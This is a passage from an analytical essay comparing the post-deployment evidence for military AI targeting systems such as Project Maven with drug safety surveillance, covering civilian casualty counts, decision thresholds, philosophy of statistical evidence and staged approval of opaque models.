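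Surveillance also requires somebody to find the failures. A patient whose infection does not clear up usually comes back, and the laboratory can test the bacteria. But when a targeting model misses a camouflaged truck in drone video, the people who hid the truck will not report the error. Analysts might find some missed vehicles by reviewing the video, particularly if another sensor detected something there. They would find fewer of the best-hidden ones, so their figures would overstate the model's performance.

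The medical remedy is most promising against paint and dummy launchers. Engineers can photograph these, learn how they differ from the real thing and test the next model on both. An army that withdraws a model for a week also loses only some of its ability to find trucks. The remedy is much less promising against fighters in civilian clothes. A laboratory can identify resistant bacteria by adding the drug and waiting, but an army has no comparable test for whether a man in a field is a fighter, and more training on pictures of men in fields will not provide one.

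## Finding out what happened after use

An army can correct a model only if it learns which strikes went wrong. Doctors need the same kind of information about drugs, because trials before approval are too small to reveal rare harms. If 3,000 patients take a new drug in trials and none develops liver failure, the true risk could still be as high as one in 1,000, by the rule of three. Among a million patients, that would mean 1,000 cases. People trust established drugs such as lithium partly because doctors kept looking for harm for decades after the first trials.

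### Watching a drug after approval

In the United States, doctors and patients can report suspected side effects to the FDA, and drug companies must pass on the serious ones they hear about. Analysts look for reactions that are reported unusually often with one drug. Suppose 10% of 200 reports about a new painkiller mention liver failure, compared with 1% of reports about other drugs. That difference would be a reason to investigate, but the reports cannot be used to calculate the risk because they leave out everyone who took the drug without trouble. To measure the risk, researchers use registries, prescription records or new trials, which can also include patients who were not harmed. The FDA can then require a new warning on the label or press the company to withdraw the drug.

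Voluntary reports can also exaggerate a risk. From the late 1960s, Mogens Schou and colleagues collected reports of babies whose mothers had taken lithium in early pregnancy. Of the 225 babies on their register, 18 (8%) had defects of the heart or major blood vessels. But doctors were probably more likely to report a baby with a defect than a healthy one. In 2017 Elisabetta Patorno and colleagues used insurance records of about 1.3 million pregnancies, which did not depend on anyone choosing to report. They found heart defects in 2.4% of the babies exposed to lithium and 1.2% of the others.

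The painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) went from approval to withdrawal in a little over five years.

- **May 1999:** the FDA approved it.
- **November 2000:** researchers published a trial of about 8,000 arthritis patients, in which 0.4% of those on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% on an older painkiller, naproxen. The manufacturer, Merck, argued that naproxen protected the heart.
- **April 2002:** the FDA approved a label that described the heart findings.
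- **September 2004:** Merck withdrew the drug after a trial in 2,586 people, which compared it with a placebo to see whether it prevented growths in the bowel. Heart attacks, strokes and similar events had affected 46 people on Vioxx and 26 on placebo.

David Graham, an FDA safety officer, and his colleagues later estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Doctors' reports of individual cases could hardly have shown that the drug was responsible, because heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, and a doctor whose patient had one had little reason to suspect the painkiller.

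Most side effects never reach a regulator. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that, in the median study, 94% of side effects went unreported. Researchers can partly make up for this with hospital and prescription records, which exist whether or not anyone suspects the drug. Armies seldom have similar records of the people they attack.

### Where the loop breaks after a strike

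After a strike, analysts first assess the damage, usually from drone or satellite images. They check whether the weapon hit the target, whether the target can still function and whether it needs another strike. If somebody reports that civilians died, other staff compare the report with strike logs and video to decide whether it is credible. Investigators may then look for the cause. To correct a targeting model, engineers would also need to know which version flagged the target, what data it received, what score it gave and what the target really was.

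Damage assessments don't usually answer the last of these questions. In September 2015 the US-led coalition fighting Islamic State bombed the homes of Basim Razzo and his brother near Mosul, killing four members of the family. The coalition posted a video of the strike and said it had destroyed a car-bomb factory. The images correctly showed two destroyed buildings, so the strike would count as a success in any record of hits and misses. A strike can also bury or burn the bodies, clothes and phones that would show who was there.

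Armies may then record the dead as fighters. In 2012 the New York Times reported that the Obama administration counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence proved otherwise after their deaths. The Intercept (2019) described a case in Somalia in which the US military treated a dead person as a terrorist, though it apparently didn't consider that person even associated with al-Shabaab, the armed group it was fighting.

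This habit would corrupt a model's record as well as the public count. Suppose a model marks ten people as fighters, a strike kills them all, and four were civilians. If the army records ten dead fighters, the model appears to have been right every time instead of six times in ten. If engineers then train the next version on those records, it will learn to mark more people who resemble the four civilians.

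### Official and independent counts

Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal made the best-known attempt to check official figures on the ground, published in the New York Times Magazine in November 2017. Between April 2016 and June 2017 they visited the sites of nearly 150 strikes in northern Iraq, soon after Islamic State lost the territory. For the core of their survey, they tried to identify every strike in three areas, 103 in all. They interviewed survivors and officials, examined bomb fragments and satellite images, and gave the coalition the coordinates to compare with its logs.

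They found that about one strike in five had killed civilians, 31 times the rate of one in 157 implied by the coalition's figures. In about half of the strikes that killed civilians, they could find no Islamic State target nearby.

A sample of 103 has a margin of error of about

1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 103) ≈ 8 percentage points,

but even a rate of 12% would be 19 times the official one. A more serious limitation is that all three areas were inhabited, while the coalition's figure covered the whole of Iraq, including strikes in open country. The multiple of 31 may therefore not apply nationally. The great strength of the design is that Khan and Gopal investigated every strike they could identify, whether or not anyone had complained about it.

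The gap can be much smaller for a single incident that officials agree to examine. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) compares the Pentagon's annual report on civilian casualties with the findings of Airwars, a group that records civilian harm in war. The Pentagon accepted 80 deaths from an attack on a port in Yemen in April 2025, while Airwars counted at least 84. The Pentagon also accepted five deaths from a strike on a house in Sanaa that month, slightly more than Airwars had found.

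But the Pentagon accepted only three incidents from that campaign, with 153 deaths, while Airwars documented at least 30 incidents and at least 224 deaths. The military learned of all three through Airwars. The public report appeared in August 2026, about 16 months after the port attack. Engineers who waited for it before correcting a model might have replaced that model several times by then.

### US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

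Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the Maven Smart System, brought computer vision to a US base in Somalia in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) uses Airwars data to compare the two years before that date with the two years after. The Intercept published the same analysis as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The figures in the table come from Bot Mutiny's summary, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for the deaths per strike, which are calculated from those figures.

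| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, but the number of strikes also more than doubled. If strikes had gone on killing civilians at the earlier average rate, 153 of them would have killed

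153 × 25 ÷ 64 ≈ 60 people.

So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the larger number of strikes, and about 19 to a higher toll per strike.

That higher toll is weak evidence that targeting became less accurate. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. Those shares differ by roughly six percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11, so chance alone could explain the difference. A few very deadly strikes could also shift the average number of deaths considerably.

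Other things changed at about the same time. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities. Until then, according to Bot Mutiny, US forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. The looser rules took effect about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period already includes some strikes under them. Comparing those nine months with the nine months after Maven arrived would better separate its effect from that of the rules, but would involve even fewer strikes.

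Maven could have increased civilian deaths without making strikes less accurate, because its purposes included finding more targets and speeding up attacks. Similarly, a drug harms more people if doctors prescribe it twice as often, even if it is no more toxic. But the rule changes would also have produced more strikes, and Airwars' data cannot be used to separate their effect from Maven's.

To isolate Maven's effect, researchers could compare strikes with and without it in the same months and under the same rules, but they would need to know which strikes used it. That information is classified, and The Intercept judged that outsiders could rarely identify enough cases to draw significant conclusions. Even Pentagon analysts with full access would have to account for the fact that commanders may have used Maven for harder or easier targets.

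Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair answer to anyone who says that experience has already proved its benefits. But the comparison is too crude to rule out a modest reduction in harm or to show that Maven caused the extra deaths.

Counts of strikes and civilian harm are uncertain. *Back Again* (2023), a study of US strikes in Somalia, uses data from Airwars, which combines US and Somali news reports, military statements, Amnesty's findings, official documents and social media. After excluding claims that Airwars considered unsubstantiated, the study counted 329 likely strikes on al-Shabaab or al-Qaeda, of which US Africa Command (AFRICOM) had claimed 245. An earlier Airwars dataset, described by The Intercept, included 61 alleged cases of civilian harm since 2007, of which 31 were confirmed by AFRICOM or supported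 by at least two credible sources. The Washington think tank New America had a much lower count, of between two and 18 civilian casualties since 2017, according to Defense One's *The Hidden Damage of Trump’s Secret War in Somalia* (2019). If journalists paid more attention to Somalia as the strikes increased, they may also have found a larger share of the deaths.

AFRICOM's figures were lower still. According to PRI (2019), it denied killing any civilians until April 2019, when it acknowledged two casualties from a strike a year earlier and blamed a reporting error. The Intercept (2020) found from internal documents that AFRICOM tracked reports of at least 18 civilian casualties in the first half of 2019, but by February 2020 it had acknowledged none for 2019. AFRICOM told critics that outsiders did not have access to its intelligence methods. In 2025 it stopped publishing casualty estimates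 and assessments of civilian harm, so anyone who repeated Shabibi's comparison today would have even less official information. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026) counts at least 104 strikes since January.

Bot Mutiny notes that the Intercept article includes no response from the Pentagon. A Palantir spokesperson called Maven's technology critical to deterring war and protecting civilians, but the quoted reply included no figures.

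Shabibi also describes one strike in which Maven's role is known. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, who lost an arm in the attack, said he and two friends were farm labourers driving home. Both friends died. The military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. The public learned of Maven's part in the attack only in 2026, from Katrina Manson's book on the programme.

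If Barakat's account is true, the detector correctly identified a vehicle, and the mistake was treating its occupants as a threat. An engineer who scored the model only on whether it had found a vehicle would record a success, and only an investigation of who was inside could reveal the error.

### The school in Minab

The strike on the school in Minab received far more attention than any in Somalia, yet almost eight months later the Pentagon had still not published its findings. A UN fact-finding mission reported that a US airstrike had hit the school with two cruise missiles, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In March a preliminary US military inquiry had also found that the United States was responsible and had used outdated targeting data. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that this showed a failure to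 take all feasible precautions. The New York Times (2026) reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency had coded the building as a military target, although satellite images showed a sports field and blue and pink walls.

The number of dead is less certain. The mission put it at 157, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes. *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime* (Yeung, 2026) gives at least 156, including 120 children and 26 teachers. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. Amnesty International could not confirm a toll because its researchers could not enter the country (*Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school*, 2026).

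Most of what is known about AI's part in the strike comes from unnamed people. According to EconoTimes, people who spoke to Bloomberg said that military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility and that Maven included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. Maven had cut the time spent on proposed target lists from hours to minutes, and some staff trusted its recommendations too much. Civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. On this account, the false label was already in the records and nobody corrected it before the strike. There is no public evidence that an image detector mistook the school for something else.

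The accounts differ on whether anyone received a warning. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform repeatedly alerted users to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored the alerts for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Bloomberg's sources said that some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated entries. Both accounts could be true if the alerts and Maven's recommendations appeared in different programs or reached different people. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision.

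The legal question is also open. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, which is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. *UN Report* (2026) says the mission concluded that US forces had aimed at the school building, not hit it by accident while attacking the base next door. This is compatible with the preliminary US finding, because people can aim at a building they wrongly believe to be military. Whether anyone committed a crime depends partly on what the people involved knew and what they had checked.

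Each explanation requires a different correction. If the old record was the main cause, the military needs to connect its databases and review old entries. If staff ignored alerts, it might have to block a strike until someone has rechecked the target. If people trusted Maven too readily, they may need more time or different training. Retraining an image detector might not fix any of these problems.

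Investigators submitted their findings to US Central Command in April, according to the report carried by KEYT, and an official blamed the later delay on failures that went back years. Bloomberg's sources said senior officials planned to wait until after the November elections. Meanwhile, the Pentagon had decided in 2026 to make the Maven Smart System a permanent programme across the armed forces. The FDA left Vioxx on sale while its risks were disputed, but outside doctors could at least read the published trials and stop prescribing it.

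### Whether people are any easier to check

Defenders of targeting models can reply that armies know just as little about the results of human targeting. Khan and Gopal finished their survey before Maven reached Iraq, so people chose those targets without it. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting and civilian harm, told The Intercept (2026) that forces commonly relied on outdated imagery. Khan later obtained the military's casualty assessments and found that the military blamed misidentification in only 4% of cases. At the sites she and her colleagues visited, it was a major factor in 17% of cases.

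So poor feedback gives no reason to assume that people choose better. But it also removes the main reason for preferring the model, which is that it makes fewer mistakes. Suppose that analysts choose wrongly in 3% of strikes and the army discovers a quarter of these errors. A model chooses wrongly in 5%, but because it produces targets faster than anyone can investigate, the army discovers only a tenth of its errors. The recorded error rates would be

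- analysts: 3% × 0.25 = 0.75%
- model: 5% × 0.10 = 0.5%

and the worse method would look safer.

The lack of feedback also matters more for an opaque model because its defenders ask people to accept results in place of an explanation. This is why London made ongoing audits one of his conditions.

A model's mistakes can also spread further before anyone notices. Suppose an analyst and a model both mistake a certain kind of farm shed for a weapons store, and such sheds make up 1% of the sites they examine. If the analyst examines ten sites a day and the model 1,000, after 90 days the analyst will have wrongly nominated about nine sheds and the model about 900.

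A model could be easier to study than a person if the army kept the right records. An analyst may not remember what she noticed in a picture three months ago, but engineers could save the data behind each nomination, run the same version of the model on it again, and check whether the model repeats the mistake after retraining.

To find the mistakes, the army could send investigators to a random sample of strikes, including strikes that nobody had complained about. Khan and Gopal's work suggests that even a small team could examine about a hundred. But they could visit the sites because Islamic State had been driven out. US investigators could not visit sites in Minab, or safely visit those in areas of Somalia that al-Shabaab controls. A sample limited to places they could reach might therefore miss the areas where mistakes were most common.

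## Who bears the risk of error and who has agreed to it

Even if the evidence for a targeting model became as good as the evidence for lithium, the moral case for relying on it could still be weaker. A doctor who acts on test results puts at risk the patient she is trying to help, usually with that patient's consent, whereas a commander puts other people at risk without their consent.

### Treating a patient who may not be ill

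In 1975 two American doctors, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, published a rule for deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Let p be the probability that she has the disease, B the benefit of treating someone who has it, and H the harm of treating someone who does not. Treatment is worthwhile if the expected benefit is greater than the expected harm:

p × B > (1 − p) × H, or p > H ÷ (H + B).

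Suppose an antibiotic saves nine of every 100 patients who have a dangerous infection and causes a fatal allergic reaction in one of every 100 who don't. The threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 10%. The table shows what happens if doctors treat 1,000 patients who might be infected.

| Share who are infected | Lives the drug saves | Uninfected patients it kills | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5 | 9.5 | 5 more deaths |
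| 10% | 9 | 9 | No difference |
| 20% | 18 | 8 | 10 fewer deaths |

If 20% of patients are infected, treating everyone is right even though the other 80% don't need the drug and eight of them die from it. Nobody knows beforehand who is infected, so the drug makes each patient one percentage point more likely to survive, which gives each of them a selfish reason to take it.

A patient can also refuse, or weigh the outcomes differently from her doctor. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, work through the case of rivaroxaban, a drug that prevents blood clots from coming back but can cause bleeding. In the trial they use, it prevented 81.2% of recurrent clots and caused bleeding in an extra 4.8% of patients. For someone who thinks a bleed is as bad as a clot, the drug is therefore worthwhile if her risk of another clot is above

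4.8% ÷ 0.812 ≈ 5.9%.

Most patients consider a bleed about three-quarters as bad as a clot, which lowers the clot risk above which treatment is worthwhile to 4.4%. Some would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot, and their threshold is 0.3%. Two patients with the same 3% risk of a clot can therefore both be right to make opposite choices about treatment.

### Striking a man who may not be a fighter

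The same rule can be applied to a man whom a targeting model has marked as a member of a rocket crew. If killing a real crew member would save three lives on the attacker's side, and killing a civilian would cost one life, his own, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 3) = 25%. An army that followed the rule would therefore kill the man even if he was 70% likely to be a civilian.

Bystanders raise the threshold. If the strike will probably kill C of them whoever the man is, the condition becomes

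p > (H + C) ÷ (H + B).

If a strike is expected to kill an average of 0.5 bystanders, the threshold is 1.5 ÷ 4 = 37.5%. If it is expected to kill three, the threshold reaches 100% and no strike is worthwhile. But wherever the threshold is below 50%, the army would still be killing some people who were probably civilians.

The arithmetic is the same as for the antibiotic, but the man gains nothing at any value of p. If he is a civilian, he dies for no reason, and if he belongs to the crew, he dies for the benefit of people on the other side, in which case the calculation gives his life no weight. A low threshold is acceptable for the antibiotic because the people it harms by mistake had stood to gain from it. Because the man never stood to gain, adding up the benefits and harms does not show that he has been treated fairly.

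In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added the option of another test. A doctor should do nothing if the disease is very unlikely, treat at once if it is very likely, and test first if the probability lies in between. Armies have the same option, since they can keep watching a house before they attack it. In medicine, though, the patient bears both the discomfort of a further test and the danger of doing without it. An extra hour of watching uses up the attacker's drone time and may lose it the chance to strike. Most of the danger of not watching falls on whoever is in the house, so an army that considers mainly its own losses will watch too little before it attacks.

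### Vaccines, emergencies and soldiers

In medicine, the person harmed is not always the person who benefits, and doctors do not always ask for consent. Vaccination, which is done partly to protect others, can injure a healthy person. The oral polio vaccine caused about eight cases of paralysis a year in the United States in the 1980s and 1990s, after the natural virus had stopped spreading there. In 2000 American doctors switched to an injected vaccine that cannot cause polio. Some vaccinations have also been compulsory. In 1905 the US Supreme Court upheld a five-dollar fine on a man who had refused smallpox vaccination.

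So it must sometimes be permissible to impose a risk without consent. But a vaccinated child shares in the protection, and nobody singles out the child who will be harmed. Parents can often refuse, though refusing has consequences, and since 1988 the United States has compensated injured families without requiring them to prove fault. Some civilians in war also benefit. Many people in Mosul wanted Islamic State driven out, and may have thought some risk from coalition bombs worth taking. The parents in Minab gained nothing from a missile that hit their children's school. US forces sometimes pay the families of civilians they have killed, but they regard the payments as voluntary.

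Doctors can also justifiably operate on unconscious patients without asking, because nearly everyone would agree if they could and the operation is for the patient's own good. Research in emergencies is harder to justify, since it is partly meant to help later patients. Under a US rule from 1996, researchers may enrol people who cannot consent only if those people might benefit directly, and only after consulting the communities they will come from. An army seems unlikely to consult a town about the threshold of its targeting model, but the comparison suggests what a substitute for individual consent would involve.

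Soldiers come closest to having agreed to the risk of error. A volunteer knows that her own side's weapons may fail, and an army can fairly ask her to fly near an air-defence battery that might mistake her for the enemy. Enemy soldiers haven't agreed to be killed, and many are conscripts, but on the traditional view they lose their protection from attack by taking part in the war. Neither point applies to a civilian, such as a farmer, whom the model mistakes for a fighter, because he has neither enlisted nor fought.

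### The prison yard

Under the threshold rule, a high enough probability is sufficient, whatever its source. Courts and legal philosophers have long doubted this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* credits Nesson with a famous example in which 100 prisoners are exercising in a yard when 99 of them attack and kill the only guard. One takes no part, and no evidence shows which. A prisoner picked at random is 99% likely to be guilty. Most people still think a court should not convict him, though they would accept the word of an eyewitness who is right less than 99% of the time.

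If a 99% probability of guilt were enough to convict one of the prisoners, it would be enough to convict all of them, and the court would know it had punished an innocent man. Doctors routinely do the equivalent. If 99 of 100 patients have an infection and nobody can tell which one does not, they treat all 100, and nobody thinks the uninfected patient has been wronged. Philosophers disagree about what the evidence against the prisoners lacks, and their answers have different implications for a targeting model.

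Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, thinks that statistical evidence alone lacks a causal connection to the event it is used to prove. In her example, a taxi forces a woman off the road at night, and the only evidence of who owned it is that Red Cab runs six of every ten taxis in town. A witness's report that the taxi looked red would have a causal connection, because the taxi's being red would explain why it looked red to him. The six-in-ten figure has no such connection to the accident. A jury that relied on it alone might reach the right verdict, but only by luck, and Thomson thinks it unjust to impose a penalty on that basis even if the defendant deserves it. She adds that the more a mistake would harm someone else, the surer people must be of their grounds.

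A good detector of missile launchers passes Thomson's test, because the launcher's shape causes the image pattern that causes the label. A detector that has learned to recognise camouflage nets does much worse, and so may a model that marks people who often change phones, since joining an armed group is only one possible reason to do so. On this account opacity is a problem in itself, because a commander who doesn't know what a model responded to can't tell whether a correct label was luck. Testers can partly make up for this with checks like Shaya's, which blanked out the vehicles.

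Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, give a different answer. They call a belief *sensitive* if the person who holds it would most probably not have held it if it were false. An eyewitness's evidence is usually sensitive, because she would probably not have said that the man attacked the guard if he had not. The prison-yard evidence is not sensitive, because the figure would still have been 99% if this prisoner had been the innocent one, and a court that relied on it would still have convicted him.

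A model's flag can be sensitive because most civilians do not get one, but whether it is sensitive for a particular man depends on how often the model flags civilians like him. In the earlier town example, the model wrongly flagged 99 of 9,900 civilians. Suppose 100 of those civilians are fighters' brothers and cousins who share houses and phones with them, and 60 of the 99 false alarms are among these relatives. The model wrongly flags 60% of the relatives but only 0.4% of the other civilians. If it flags a fighter's brother, it would probably have flagged him even if he were a civilian. Testers can measure this without understanding the network, as long as they test it on civilians who resemble fighters as closely as possible.

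Enoch and colleagues distrust bare statistics for a practical reason, not because they think courts should care about sensitivity for its own sake. They imagine a man outside a stadium where 98% of the crowd got in without paying. If courts convict on that figure alone, he will be punished whether or not he buys a ticket, so he might as well not buy one. The same reasoning applies in war. If a model marks men as targets because of where they live and whom they know, a man cannot make himself safer by refusing to fight, and an armed group may find it easier to recruit him. If the model instead responded to carrying weapons, he could stay safe by not carrying them.

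The philosopher Sarah Moss holds that proof beyond reasonable doubt requires knowledge. According to a review in Jotwell, she thinks a juror knows that someone is guilty only if the juror can rule out the relevant possibilities in which he is not. In the prison yard example, nobody can rule out that the accused is the man who stood aside. Moss thinks we often have a moral duty to keep in mind that a person may be an exception to the statistics about his group. Smartt (2020) rejects her account in *Reconsidering the rule of consideration*, arguing that it depends on this duty.

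Moss's account is demanding, but an analyst can act on it. If a model marks a man because he often moves house and changes phones, the obvious innocent explanation is that he is fleeing the bombing, and the analyst should look for evidence that would rule this out. The 20-second checks that one officer described for Lavender would have ruled out hardly any innocent explanations.

### Whether all evidence is statistical

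Sceptics reply that these distinctions are illusory because all evidence is ultimately statistical. A court trusts an eyewitness because witnesses like her are usually right. If she is right 70% of the time, 30 of every 100 people she identifies are innocent, and they gain little from the evidence being of a better kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a minority of writers who consider the preference for witnesses merely a bias. Krauss (2022) also argues in *Statistical Evidence* that statistics alone can be enough for a conviction.

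Thomson grants much of this. People may well need statistics to judge how far to trust a witness's eyes, but they are still judging whether the colour of the taxi caused her to say "red". Thomson thinks witnesses supply something that a higher probability does not, though she doesn't claim that they are more reliable.

Ross (2021) points out in *Justice in epistemic gaps* that refusing to act on statistics can also be unjust. He draws on lawsuits over medicines and industrial injuries in which somebody clearly harmed the victims but nobody can show who. In 1980 the Supreme Court of California considered the case of women who had developed cancer because their mothers had taken a drug during pregnancy. Many companies had sold the drug, and the women could not prove which company had made the pills their mothers took. The court allowed them to sue several makers, each of which would pay in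 proportion to its market share.

A defender of targeting models could make a similar point about people living under rocket fire, who suffer if the army waits for better evidence. But a company that sold 30% of the pills can pay 30% of the damages, while a strike that kills a man cannot be divided, and the army cannot compensate him if it was wrong. Ross's argument therefore supports acting on statistics when the result can be divided or reversed, as with moving a patrol or searching a house, much more than it supports a strike.

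The sceptics are probably right that no sharp line separates statistical evidence from other kinds, and doctors could hardly work if one did. Djulbegovic and colleagues note that an individual patient's risk is unknowable, and that results from groups are the best evidence doctors have. This is acceptable in medicine because the doctor uses those results for the patient's own sake. When an army uses group results against a man for the sake of others, it seems reasonable for him to ask what it knows about him in particular.

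### Liability to attack and the benefit of the doubt

Courts may be the wrong comparison for war, because an attack is not a punishment and no army proves its case beyond reasonable doubt before firing. How much evidence an army needs about each person depends partly on what makes someone a legitimate target.

*Limiting the Killing in War* contrasts two philosophers' views on who may be attacked in war. Michael Walzer considers soldiers on both sides moral equals, who may attack one another whichever side is in the right. On his view, good evidence that a man is an enemy soldier, such as a uniform, is enough to justify attacking him. Jeff McMahan thinks that a person is liable to attack only because of what he himself has done, including deciding to fight in an unjust war. Even a model that identified soldiers perfectly could not show whether a frightened conscript had done enough to be liable.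 Human soldiers can't tell either, and McMahan accepts that the law should, for practical reasons, treat soldiers on both sides alike, so his view gives little reason to object to opaque models in particular. On both views, a civilian who has done nothing is not liable, even if he closely resembles a fighter.

In *Artificial Intelligence and The Just War Proportionality Principle*, Chapa uses Derek Parfit's distinction between acts that are right relative to the evidence a person had at the time and acts that are right relative to the facts. A commander who kills a civilian after a careful check may be blameless because her evidence was good, even though the civilian was not liable to be killed. A commander who fires at random and hits a real fighter has perhaps done him no injustice, but she has still acted wrongly, as a jury would if it tossed a coin and happened to convict a guilty man.

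The law of war judges commanders on the evidence they had and gives potential targets the benefit of the doubt, but Additional Protocol I does not specify how much doubt is enough to protect someone. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the rule applied only in cases of substantial doubt. In 2003 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that soldiers must not attack a person unless it is reasonable to believe that he is a combatant. The US Defense Department revised its manual in 2023 to require commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

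None of these standards is a percentage, but the 25% threshold in the rocket-crew example would fail all of them, and so would the flags in the town, only 48% of which were right. The flags at the front, where 96% were right, are harder to judge. So is a military version of the prison yard, in which 99 of the 100 men in a village are known to be fighters. The rule on precautions requires an attacker to do whatever is feasible to verify the target, however confident she is, so having only 1% doubt would not excuse her from checking. It is often feasible to see whether a man is armed.

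### Strikes on patterns of behaviour

Armies were killing people on the basis of patterns well before they used neural networks to find those patterns. In *signature strikes*, US forces and the CIA attacked people whose names they did not know but whose behaviour seemed typical of militants. The New York Times reported in 2012 that some officials thought the criteria too lax, because men loading fertiliser onto a truck could be either bomb-makers or farmers.

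In 2013 Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, examined the signatures the United States was reported to use. He concluded that some, such as transporting weapons, could identify a lawful target, but others, such as being a man of military age in an area where militants were active, could not. For a third group of signatures, it depended on facts the attackers were unlikely to have.

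Heller could sort the signatures because somebody had put them into words. A lawyer can't do the same with a signature that an opaque model has learned from thousands of phone records. The model might have learned to recognise the transport of weapons or merely the habits of young men in a certain valley, and either could produce a good score on a test in which most young men from that valley were militants. This seems a better objection to opacity than the general complaint that machines cannot give reasons. It applies mainly to models that nominate people, because a model that detects launchers is looking for something lawyers have already approved.

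Downey worries that in AI target recognition, potential violence is conjured up from statistical predictions to justify actual violence. This fairly describes a strike on someone for what a model predicts he will do, but it fits less well when a camera shows a launcher being loaded. An opinion article in Responsible Statecraft goes further, arguing that armies now let opaque systems decide what evidence justifies killing a person. That is too strong as a general claim, because people still approve the strikes, but it is close to true when the person approving a target sees only a name and a score.

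### If the model kills fewer civilians

All these objections face a strong reply. Suppose an army is fighting in a town with 10,000 civilians. In a month, it will kill 30 of them by mistake if human analysts choose the targets, but 20 if an opaque model helps to choose. The model therefore lowers each civilian's risk from 0.3% to 0.2%. Nobody has asked the civilians, but they would surely choose the model if asked, just as an unconscious patient would choose the operation. If the army insisted on the analysts because their evidence is of a better kind, ten more civilians would die.

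Enoch and colleagues make the same argument about courts. They ask which of two legal systems a parent would want for her children: one that convicts only on evidence that gives knowledge of guilt, or one that relies on less respectable evidence but convicts fewer innocent people. They think anyone who chose the first would be making a fetish of knowledge, a charge they return to in *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?* Their argument is a serious problem for anyone who uses Thomson's or Moss's account to reject a more accurate model. It is also London's argument about the cancers that a simpler model misses, applied to war.

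Heller (2023) defends autonomous weapons partly on this ground. He writes that their critics compare them with a soldier who sees accurately, thinks rationally and controls his emotions, and that decades of psychological research show no such person exists. A reply, *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), objects that people and machines now choose targets together, and that nobody can easily assign their linked errors to one or the other. This objection changes what to count more than it weakens Heller's argument. The people in the town need to know how many civilians the army kills with the model and how many it kills without it, whoever makes the mistakes.

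The civilians' preference for the model over the analysts also does not mean they have agreed to the attacks, just as a man who would rather be robbed of ten dollars than of fifty has not agreed to be robbed. Their preference is a good reason for an army to use the model in attacks that would be justified anyway. It does not help justify an attack that would otherwise be wrong, or excuse the army from checking a particular man if it has time. A third method, such as using the model and then watching the target for an hour, might kill only ten, and the civilians would prefer that to either.

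Civilians also care about the total number of deaths, not the error rate. If analysts choose 600 targets a month and are wrong about 5% of them, the result is 30 wrongful strikes. If the model is wrong about only 2% but the army uses it to attack 2,500 targets a month, the result is 50. A civilian would then be right to prefer the analysts, even though they are less accurate. A patient never faces this problem with a better diagnostic test, because using it does not bring the hospital more patients.

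Some people may also face greater danger even if the total is smaller. Suppose 500 of the town's civilians fled there from elsewhere, and the model tends to misclassify their movements as those of fighters.

| | Deaths with analysts | Deaths with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 500 displaced people | 1.5 (0.3%) | 10 (2%) |
| 9,500 other civilians | 28.5 (0.3%) | 10 (0.1%) |
| Total | 30 | 20 |

The other residents are much safer with the model, while the displaced people are nearly seven times as likely to die. Someone who did not know which group she belonged to would still choose the model, but the displaced people know and have good reason to refuse it. Testers could find the difference by reporting false alarms separately for each group, if they think to check displaced people as a group.

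## Deciding whether a tested but opaque targeting model may be used

A weapons reviewer has to decide about one model at a time. London, who defends opaque diagnostic models, has also proposed with Danks that governments approve self-driving cars in stages, much as the FDA approves drugs (*Regulating Autonomous Vehicles*, 2018). Standards for ordinary cars call for testing parts such as brakes in known conditions, but a self-driving car has to identify the conditions it is in, and nobody can list them all beforehand. The same is true of a detector on a drone over a battlefield.

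### Introducing a model in stages

Under this proposal, a regulator approves an *ensemble*, which is the hardware and software together with the assumptions about where and how people will use them. London and Danks give the example of a delivery truck that runs from an airport to a few depots on controlled roads. If the owner sends the same truck, with the same software, to any address in a city, that is a different ensemble and needs new tests. For a targeting model, the ensemble would include the software version, the sensor, the type of target and the place.

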